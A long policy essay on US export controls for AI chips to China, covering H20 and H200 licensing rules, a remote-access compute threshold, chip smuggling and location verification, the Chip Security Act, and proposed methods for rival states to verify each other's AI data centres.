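The restriction lasted three months. In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Neither a new chip nor a new training method prompted the reversal.

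On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented this through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. The rule still requires a licence, but officials now review applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit products that already existed.

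This rule is much harder to design around than the earlier ones. It covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published it. Exports of a chip to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers since the chip's launch. A special version for China, like the A800 or the H20, would have no American sales, so its export limit would be zero. Exporters have to explain any change to a chip's specifications, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment. Because most of these chips come from Taiwan, sending them through a US laboratory also makes them subject to a 25 percent import tariff, as The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains.

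Unlike a performance limit, the volume cap grows while American customers are still buying the H200 and stops growing once they have all moved on to newer chips. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) cite an estimate that the cap allows just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that they say Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The conditions on who uses the chips are weaker than those on the chips themselves, because, in Tang and Tran's view, American officials will find it very hard to check anything once the chips are in China.

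### A rule that nobody enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious attempt to move beyond limits on single chips. BIS published it on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It divided countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy freely, China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and most countries in between received a quota of 790 million TPP each. A country could double its quota by making certain commitments to the US government. The rule also controlled exports of some trained models.

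Exporters were due to comply with most of BIS's rule on export controls for AI chips by May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement "in the future", according to the firm's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS didn't formally remove most of the rule until November 19, 2026, 18 months later.

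The unenforced rule had overwritten parts of the older regulations, so lawyers couldn't be sure which requirements still applied to, say, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reports BIS's position that the older licence requirements had never lapsed. But The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* quotes Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, saying that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, without a licence. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) relays a claim that they bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way, though no published data confirms the number.

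BIS issued guidance against such sales at the end of May 2026, more than a year after it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. The guidance applies to future sales, and The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* points out that data centres that already had the chips could keep running them.

| US action | Date | What weakened it | Months later | Next US step | Months after the original action |
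|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on speed and links | October 2022 | Nvidia offers the A800 | 1 | Revised limits | 12 |
| Limits on TPP and density | October 2023 | Reports of the H20 | 1 | Licence requirement for the H20 | 18 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | BIS announces it won't enforce the rule | 4 | Guidance on foreign subsidiaries | 16 |
| Licence requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | Washington promises to grant licences | 3 | H200 rule | 9 |

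Most of the 12 to 18 months was spent noticing that a limit had stopped working and agreeing on a response. Legal procedure caused little of the delay. BIS can skip the usual notice-and-comment period, and it turned the president's H200 announcement into a binding rule in five weeks. BIS could notice and respond sooner if, for example, it committed to reviewing the thresholds whenever a manufacturer announces a chip for a restricted market.

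### Limiting total compute

Until last month, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could rent one abroad. The law firm Wiley explains why in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and repeated this in 2014. The 2022 chip limits did not change that opinion, so renting remained possible for another 49 months.

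On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security published an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country such as China. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Officials will decide applications case by case.

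Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000. In H100s, that is:

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips*

The requirement also applies to chips a data centre already owns if the operator later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Operators who already served such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt because BIS doesn't consider them the same kind of threat. An operator relying on that exemption has to know what its customer is running, which may be hard to tell from outside.

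The same rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

### What new chips do to each kind of limit

A limit on the performance of individual chips doesn't cap how many a customer may have. While the H20 was legal, no rule stopped a Chinese company from buying about 5,070 H20s to match the arithmetic capacity of 760 H100s, though it would pay more for electricity and networking, and the chips would work together less efficiently. An aggregate limit would cap the customer's total computing power, so switching to a different chip would change only how many it could have.

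| Chip | TPP | Chips that add up to 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | 5,070 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |

If Nvidia releases a chip twice as fast as the B200, about 170 of those chips will reach the threshold, and BIS won't have to revise the rule. Customers also couldn't get more computing power under the threshold by choosing chips with slower links or larger dies.

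The new rule still partly depends on the old ones, though. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering chips in the categories defined by the per-chip thresholds, so a chip like the H20, which stays just below those thresholds, would seem to fall outside the aggregate limit too. Even if BIS counted such chips, TPP would still leave out memory. The 5,070 H20s in the table have about eight times the combined memory speed of 760 H100s, which would make them much better at serving a model to customers or generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

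Customers can also divide their work. Writing about cloud computing thresholds in general, Tang and Tran's working group noted that regulators might have to set the threshold ten times lower if a developer could split a job across roughly ten clusters. BIS has partly dealt with this by adding up the TPP of "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to operate as one. It is less clear whether this covers a customer who rents 700 H100s from each of eight unrelated companies and connects them itself using low-communication training. Even if splitting the work wasted a third of the compute, the customer would have the equivalent of about 3,700 H100s, nearly five times the threshold. Lowering the threshold would help, but Tang and Tran warn that it would mean closer monitoring of universities and start-ups that are doing nothing wrong.

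### What better algorithms do to an aggregate limit

At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s could carry out about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, almost exactly the amount used in the main training run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the Chinese model from the earlier example. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the same chips more than a century. The threshold is therefore strict for the largest developers, but a patient customer could still train a good model without a licence.

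The table shows how many days 760 H100s would need to train a model as capable as DeepSeek-V4-Pro if the compute required keeps falling. The rates of decline used are the rough average of threefold a year and the two ends of Ho and colleagues' interval.

| | Falling 1.8-fold a year | Falling 3-fold a year | Falling 5.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 368 | 368 | 368 |
| After 1 year | 204 | 123 | 69 |
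| After 2 years | 114 | 41 | 13 |
| After 3 years | 63 | 14 | 2.5 |

Nobody would have to break the rule, redesign a chip or even buy a new one. But these figures assume that efficient methods work as well on a few hundred chips as on a hundred thousand. Experiments on scale by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that they often don't, in which case the limit would stay accurate for longer. The figures also assume that BIS leaves the threshold alone, though it could change it. However, a new chip comes with a launch date and a specification sheet, while a company may keep an efficiency gain secret for months. BIS has been slow to react even to changes that Nvidia announced publicly.

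### Did the limits reduce Chinese developers' compute?

Outsiders have no good measurement of how much compute Chinese developers have, or would have had without the controls. The evidence is mostly indirect, and it suggests that the controls limited developers' compute, but only after more than a year.

The 2022 limits can't have reduced China's supply of computing power much, because the A800 and H800 did arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100 they replaced. Purchases were seriously restricted only from autumn 2023, when it became illegal to sell those chips to China. Even then, companies kept the chips they had. In December 2024, more than a year after Nvidia had to stop selling H800s to China, DeepSeek released its V3 model and reported training it on 2,048 of them. That cluster has a total TPP of about 32 million, so renting its equivalent abroad would now require a licence.

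A simple model shows why the effect is slow. Suppose developers' compute had been growing by a factor *g* each year, and that from some date every new chip they buy has only a sixth of the power, which is roughly how Tang and Tran compare the H20 with the H200. After *t* years:

*compute as a share of what it would have been = [1 + (g^t − 1) ÷ 6] ÷ g^t*

If *g* is 2.5, the recent rate for world sales, developers would have 50 percent of their expected compute after one year, 30 percent after two and 22 percent after three. Models released in early 2025 would have reflected perhaps half of the eventual effect of the 2023 limits, and only if buyers had no other source of chips.

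Chinese companies also rented compute abroad, bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and smugglers, and used domestic chips, so the real shortfall must be smaller than the model estimates. No one knows how much smaller. Tang and Tran's working group treats the shortage as real and argues that H200 sales would help Chinese companies make up for it in the short term. Huawei's admission that it can't meet demand for its own chips is consistent with a shortage.

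Early signs suggest that limits on renting chips work faster than limits on buying them, since a customer who loses access to a rented chip can no longer use it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled in about two weeks after the November rule. The figure is second-hand, and some of the delayed business may resume once operators get licences. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may move their training back to China and keep running finished models overseas. These developers had time to prepare, because Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had revealed the plan by late August.

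The evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret because China now restricts chip imports as well. Tang and Tran cite reports that the Chinese government approves foreign chips selectively, sometimes only if the buyer also purchases a minimum share of domestic ones, and has told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary. A Chinese developer without H200s may therefore be short of compute because the US refused an export licence or China refused the import.

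## How soon could exported chips prove where they are?

Smugglers buy AI chips in a country where the sale is legal and send them on to China, and American officials often don't find out. Supporters of location verification want exported chips to answer timed messages from servers in known places, so that officials can tell when a chip isn't where it should be.

Engineering is the slow part of most hardware controls, but for location checks it may take less time than legislation. Recent chips already contain most of what a basic check needs, and one estimate puts the remaining work at as little as six months. For almost 19 months, Congress has been considering a bill that would require such checks.

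### How chips reach China

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but they often don't know who the final customer is. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches that customer, and that smugglers can divert it at any of those sales. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) on how the smuggling usually works. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, then someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment can contain a handful of chips or 10,000.

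By one estimate, more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. If each chip matched an H100, they could carry out about 14 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which sets a minimum, and researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest. Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 percent of smuggling goes undetected. The true total would be twice what investigators have found at 50 percent, and ten times as much at 90 percent. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes one large case, in which the Justice Department charged three people in March with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China.

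Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he acknowledged to senators that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

### Timing a signed reply

To start the check, a "landmark" server at a location the verifier already knows sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number the server has never used before. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its hardware and sends back the signature. The server then tests the signature against the public key on record for that chip. As long as nobody has copied the private key, a valid signature means this chip produced the reply. The chip can't have prepared the reply in advance, because nobody could have predicted the number.

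The server also measures how long the exchange took, which limits how far away the chip can be. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

*greatest possible distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond of such delay adds 100 kilometres to the limit.

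Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. The main island of Hainan, the nearest sizeable part of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules China out. A reply that takes 25 milliseconds gives a limit of 2,500 kilometres, so the chip could be in China, but a busy network could also have delayed a reply from Malaysia. The server can repeat the challenge many times and keep the fastest result. It can also combine its results with those of other servers, since the chip must be within the limit that each of them measures.

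Some places are harder to check than Malaysia. Hanoi is about 135 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server in the city would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to show that a chip is not in China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET figure of about 20 miles at best for the accuracy of timed checks. That distance corresponds to a round trip of a third of a millisecond, which is possible only if the server is very close to the data centre.

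### What existing chips can do

This scheme mainly requires the chip to sign messages, which recent Nvidia chips can already do. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s that used ordinary Google Cloud servers. James Petrie, who designed the off-switch described earlier, says Nvidia's documentation shows that the processors already contain the necessary key.

The remaining work is mostly software, plus a network of landmark servers. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that a software-only system is feasible in the near future and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each:

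*100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a year*

*500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year*

These figures are consistent only if the lower one describes a much smaller network. It may, since IAPS suggests that chip designers start with the chips most at risk of diversion. Even $12.5 million is only half a percent of the value of the chips in the March smuggling case, though that figure excludes the cost of investigating whatever the servers detect.

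Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes it as a free service, also available as an open-source project, that lets customers see where their chips are, monitor their condition and verify them cryptographically. It infers location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Use was optional until November 30, 2026, when Nvidia said it would require the tool at all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The records will support export-control audits by BIS.

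Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (many of which aren't Nvidia's) and less than a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have moved in two years. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, no list of chips and no penalty for operators who refuse.

According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says the signed reports work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out the older H100 and H200. The H100 demonstration suggests that engineers could extend signed checks to those chips, but this wouldn't help with chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to let the checks run. A central register would show that those chips were missing, but not where they had gone.

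A basic location check therefore doesn't need a new chip design, but one that can withstand a determined state probably does, because today's chips don't protect the key and the firmware well enough. A new design takes about three years.

### Timed checks against inspections

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough comparison of the alternatives. It judges each method by whether an outsider can confirm the result (verifiability), whether the result is precise enough to use (accuracy), whether cheating is hard (security), and whether inspectors can repeat the test whenever they like (repeatability).

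Only timed replies and physical inspections meet all four criteria. Satellite positioning does not, because its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. CSET also rejects inventory software, video inspections, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and schemes in which the owner posts chips to an inspector. All of these fall short on security, and some are also inaccurate or hard to verify. Avellar (2026) writes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that video is becoming less reliable as evidence because an owner could use AI to create a false recording.

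To compare the two surviving methods, inspections and timed checks, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Timed checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. The likely reason is that an inspector's hundredth visit costs about as much as the first, while a server can test every chip in range daily once it is running. With so many scenarios, the ranking is unlikely to depend on one lucky guess about costs. But the simulation varied only the factors its designers included, and the ranking doesn't show that timed checks would find most of the smuggled chips.

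CSET recommends using both methods, with inspectors following up what the servers find. A made-up example shows why that would help. Say there are 1,000 foreign sites with American chips, of which 20 have sent theirs to China, and all 20 fail the timed check. Suppose 5 percent of the honest sites also fail, because of bad connections or broken equipment:

*20 + (980 × 0.05) = 69 sites to inspect*

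Most of those visits would find nothing wrong, but inspectors would have 69 sites to visit instead of 1,000. That matters because BIS is short of money and uses outdated technology. Avellar says that even the $450 million the administration has requested for the bureau in 2027 wouldn't fully meet its needs.

Timed checks also have gaps, which CSET thinks have received too little attention. Smugglers usually divert chips in transit, when the chips are boxed and can't respond to a check. Officials would notice only when a chip failed to come online at its destination, and the shell company might be gone by then.

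A timed check also can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips will pass every time because they are in Malaysia. BIS addressed that problem separately with its November rule on remote access, and enforcing that rule depends on knowing the customer.

Smugglers with enough money and skill can defeat timed checks. The checks would still make smuggling more expensive, which might deter small resellers more than government-backed buyers. Feldgoise says the exact amount of deterrence is unknowable.

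Who runs the system also affects how far officials can trust it. CSET wants one organisation to keep track of where each chip should be, however many times it changes hands, and a BIS-certified third party to operate the servers. Nvidia both sells the chips and supplies the tool that might expose its customers. It has strong legal reasons to cooperate, but CSET wants to avoid this sort of conflict of interest.

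### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory for exported advanced chips. Its original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days after the bill became law to require them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, lists Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster as the lead sponsors in the House, which received the bill on May 15, 2025. Republican Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version.

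That deadline lasted two months, until the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, changed it from 180 days to one year. The U.S. House of Representatives (2025) kept the one-year limit in an amendment text at the end of August, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee kept it in the version it approved on March 26, 2026. American Compass, a conservative policy group, gives the committee vote as 42 to 0.

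*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text and compares its deadlines with the original ones. The last column below shows the latest dates if the bill becomes law at the end of this month with those deadlines unchanged.

| Step | May 2025 text | March 2026 text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement for location checks | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
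| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement for stronger mechanisms | compulsory if suitable | optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The timing fits, since trade associations including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) complained about the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements in July 2025. But nothing published shows why the drafters made the change.

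At the average smuggling rate of 2024 and 2025, the extra six months would let through at most about 110,000 more chips, since no check would stop them all. Delay doesn't make the design obsolete, as it can with a threshold on training compute. A 10-millisecond reply will still put a chip within 1,000 kilometres in 2030, however efficient AI training becomes. The signatures may not last as well, given the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced this week.

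The requirement would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It would seem not to cover chips already installed abroad unless someone moved or resold them. But because sales are growing so fast, new chips would soon make up most of the computing power abroad.

The committee's text also leaves Commerce a good deal of choice about how to check where chips are. The department could require timed replies, but it could also accept on-site audits, or companies' own statements about their chips' locations, which wouldn't meet CSET's standards. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knew when the auditors were coming could prepare for them. CSET favours letting companies choose their methods at first, but only from those that meet its four criteria. BIS could then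 impose the best one after a trial period.

If the stronger mechanisms need new silicon and engineers wait for the December 2028 assessment before starting work, the first chips would ship in about December 2031, a year after the deadline. Commerce could meet the deadline only if engineers started before the assessment was finished, or if Commerce chose mechanisms that firmware could provide.

### Is the bill law yet?

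As of December 5, 2026, the bill is close to becoming law. Its supporters have attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

A measure in the Senate's version of the defence bill still has to survive negotiations with the House, which could explain why reports from earlier this year seem to disagree about whether the Chip Security Act was already in the bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described a move in July to add three measures on chip exports. The following month, American Compass said the Senate's package of amendments reportedly contained them, while Semafor reported that the White House opposed them. In mid-November, news reports still described the Act as under consideration.

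Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal says that Scott's approval was the last the bills needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three in the defense bill. Congress still has to vote on the final text, which may come out within days, and the president has to sign it, so the deadlines could change again.

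Another measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That would give Chinese buyers more reason to use smugglers during the year Commerce was setting up the first location checks.

### "Potentially infeasible"

The SIA, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives reacted to the idea in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", as reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview.

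Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so he has an interest in making it look practical. He says Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his description. But two weeks after the interview, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies worldwide to use its own location tool, which suggests that it thinks the basic idea can work. The H100 demonstration and CSET's analysis also suggest that the idea can work.

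The SIA's "untested" claim is better supported. No one has shown that a timed system works across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners are trying to deceive it, and Nvidia is only one of the companies that would have to comply. The committee's text partly accounts for this by requiring only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. Commerce therefore couldn't include a chip feature that doesn't exist yet in the first requirement.

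Nvidia's earlier resistance probably had more to do with sales than engineering. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of its chips, and it has had to insist that they contain no "kill switches" or back doors. A timed check needs neither, but a foreign customer who distrusts the US government may not care about the difference and might buy from Huawei instead. In June, however, a group of companies wrote in support of the bill and rejected the claim that it would hurt American sales abroad.

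Nvidia's position has also changed. Bloomberg described the new programme as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, as reported in Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Nvidia announced the programme days before Huang was due to testify in Congress. One of Nvidia's partners with customers in Malaysia told Martin that it would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for chips. Such companies could have the checks running well before December 2027.

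In the new year, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill that would require an advanced chip to have its operating licence verified before it could connect. A smuggled chip that failed a location check could then lose its licence and stop working, whereas under the current bill it would keep running while officials looked for it.

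## How soon could rival states check each other's data centres?

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, but not whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new model. If the United States and China ever agreed to slow AI development, each would want to know what the other's chips were doing without revealing its own models or customers' data. Engineers have a fairly detailed design for such a check, and parts of it are running on small numbers of chips. Estimates of the time needed to get the technology ready range from about one year to five. They all assume a serious effort, and none covers how long two rival governments would take to let each other's inspectors in.

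### From chip logs to network taps

Yonadav Shavit made one of the first detailed proposals for checking data centres in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally log a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory. The owner would keep a record of every large training run, including the data, the code and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would read the logs of a random sample of chips and ask the owner which training run had produced each fingerprint. They would then rerun short stretches of that training to confirm that one saved copy led to the next.

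The inspectors would need surprisingly few chips. If a secret run used a share *f* of a country's chips and inspectors picked *n* at random, then:

*chance of picking at least one chip from the secret run = 1 − (1 − f)^n*

If a training run uses 1 percent of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 chips has a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the run, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million.

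The chip keeps the log, so the inspectors have to trust the chip. American inspectors in China would rely on Huawei's hardware, and Chinese inspectors in the United States on Nvidia's. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats any chip that a state didn't make and assemble itself as untrusted, even after inspection. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden sabotage.

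New chips also take years to develop, while Cankaya's design goal is a system that states could deploy in weeks or months. Later designs have therefore moved the monitoring to separate devices that each state can build for itself and engineers can attach to existing chips.

### How the check would work

The data centre's operator first declares what its chips are doing, for example that a certain group of racks is running an approved model for customers.

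*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The tap turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the original produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same hash. The tap signs the hashes and sends them to the inspecting state, while the data stays with the operator.

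Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. The operator can't substitute more innocent data, because it wouldn't match the hashes the inspectors already hold. The operator also can't falsify only the records that will be checked, because the inspectors choose them after receiving the hashes.

The operator loads the selected data into a sealed cluster with no outside connection. Computers there run the declared model on the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded output. The cluster then releases only what the two states have agreed to disclose, which could be as little as "match" or "no match". If the racks were exchanging parameter updates for a training run, the declared model wouldn't reproduce that traffic. Because inspectors are checking the computation itself, they avoid much of the difficulty of telling training from inference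 by power use.

Both states have to rely on the sealed cluster. The inspecting state needs it to produce correct results, and the operator needs it to let nothing else out. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a data centre that both sides have verified. Cankaya tries to avoid needing any chip that both sides trust. In this design, separate processors from different supply chains do the same calculation and compare answers, while simple analogue parts that people can inspect control how data moves in and out. An attacker would have to compromise several different machines and make them all produce the same false answer.

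Cankaya's fallback is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. These proofs would remove much of the need for the sealed cluster, but producing one for a large model still takes far more computing than running the model.

Checking an answer by recomputing it is also difficult because the same model can give slightly different results on different machines. Computers round numbers as they add them, so changing the order of the additions can change the last digits, and occasionally the next word the model produces. The comparison has to tolerate these differences without letting the operator hide something in them.

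### What sampling can catch

Suppose inspectors recheck one record in 10,000, and the operator has falsified *k* records:

*chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^k*

With 10,000 false records, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 63 percent, and with 30,000 it is 95 percent. A large reinforcement learning run would generate far more than 30,000. A single forbidden request, such as asking an approved model to help design a pathogen, would have only a 0.01 percent chance of being in the sample. The method is therefore much better at enforcing a limit on training than at policing individual uses, although Cankaya hopes to cover both.

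Detection doesn't need to be certain if the penalty is large enough. Cankaya borrows a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which cheating doesn't pay as long as:

*chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating*

An open attacker can try again after a failure, but a state that cheats secretly while trying to stay in the agreement is exposed by its first mistake. However, a government that expected secret AI work to give it a decisive military advantage might see the gain as enormous. Deterring it would require a very high chance of detection or a very severe response.

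False alarms weaken the deterrent. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. If it ran five million checks a day and one in a million failed because of a faulty cable or a software bug, inspectors would get five false alarms daily. A cheating state could blame its violations on the same faults, and an honest state could be wrongly accused. Engineers would have to run the system long enough to learn what ordinary faults look like, and the two governments would have to agree in advance on how to investigate a failed check and how much the operator must reveal.

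### Work that stays inside the rack

A tap records what crosses a cable, but chips could do forbidden work between customers' requests and store the results, which the operator would then try to smuggle out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* adds a "Secure Gateway Device" to erase hidden signals, including analogue ones, that wouldn't show up in the hashes.

Inspectors could also limit how much data each rack sends, since answers to customers are mostly short and parameter updates are huge. With a limit of 10 megabytes per second, one update for a model with a trillion parameters would take:

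*(1 trillion × 4 bytes) ÷ 10 million bytes per second = 400,000 seconds, or 4.6 days*

But with Covenant-72B's 146-fold compression, exchanging an update would take only about 46 minutes, so a cheat who did so rarely could still make progress. The limit would also hinder legitimate services that handle a lot of video.

Periodic memory wipes could close much of this gap. If a rack lost everything except the approved model every hour or so, it couldn't build up the results of a long training run. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, explains how to prove that a wipe has happened. Inspectors send the rack enough random numbers to fill its memory and then ask for them back. Random numbers can't be compressed, so the rack can return them all only if it has overwritten what was there before.

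Amodo Design wants a wipe to take minutes. Its tests on a tray of H200s ran into practical problems, including that users can't see how a computer really allocates memory. Early results reportedly suggest that wiping a full rack would take about a day, although moving the storage drives outside the rack might bring that below an hour. If each wipe took a day, a rack that was wiped daily would have no time left to do any work.

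### Six layers of evidence

Taps are only one way to check. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues divide verification into three tasks: checking that declared work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. They describe six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all three tasks.

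| Layer | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Logs of the chip's own activity | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, compared with the declared work | Needs trusted clusters and better models of normal power use |
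| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Depends on how well they can lie |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily verify the findings |

The power sensors can reveal undeclared computing that the taps miss. If the declared work accounts for only 80 percent of the computing that a building's electricity use implies, the operator has to explain the rest.

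Governments could use the last three layers almost immediately. If a secret project had 200 staff, each with an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in any given year, the chance that at least one would report it within a year would be 87 percent. A state could make that chance far lower by picking loyal people and threatening their families, which is why Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these layers unclear.

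They say that states could "eventually" verify compliance, but give no date. They say this depends on substantial progress on many research problems, such as designing suitable taps, building small clusters that both sides can guard, and learning to detect data faked to pass the recomputation check. Until then, they expect that a determined state could get around the on-chip layer and both kinds of external device. Their analysis covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it excludes smaller projects.

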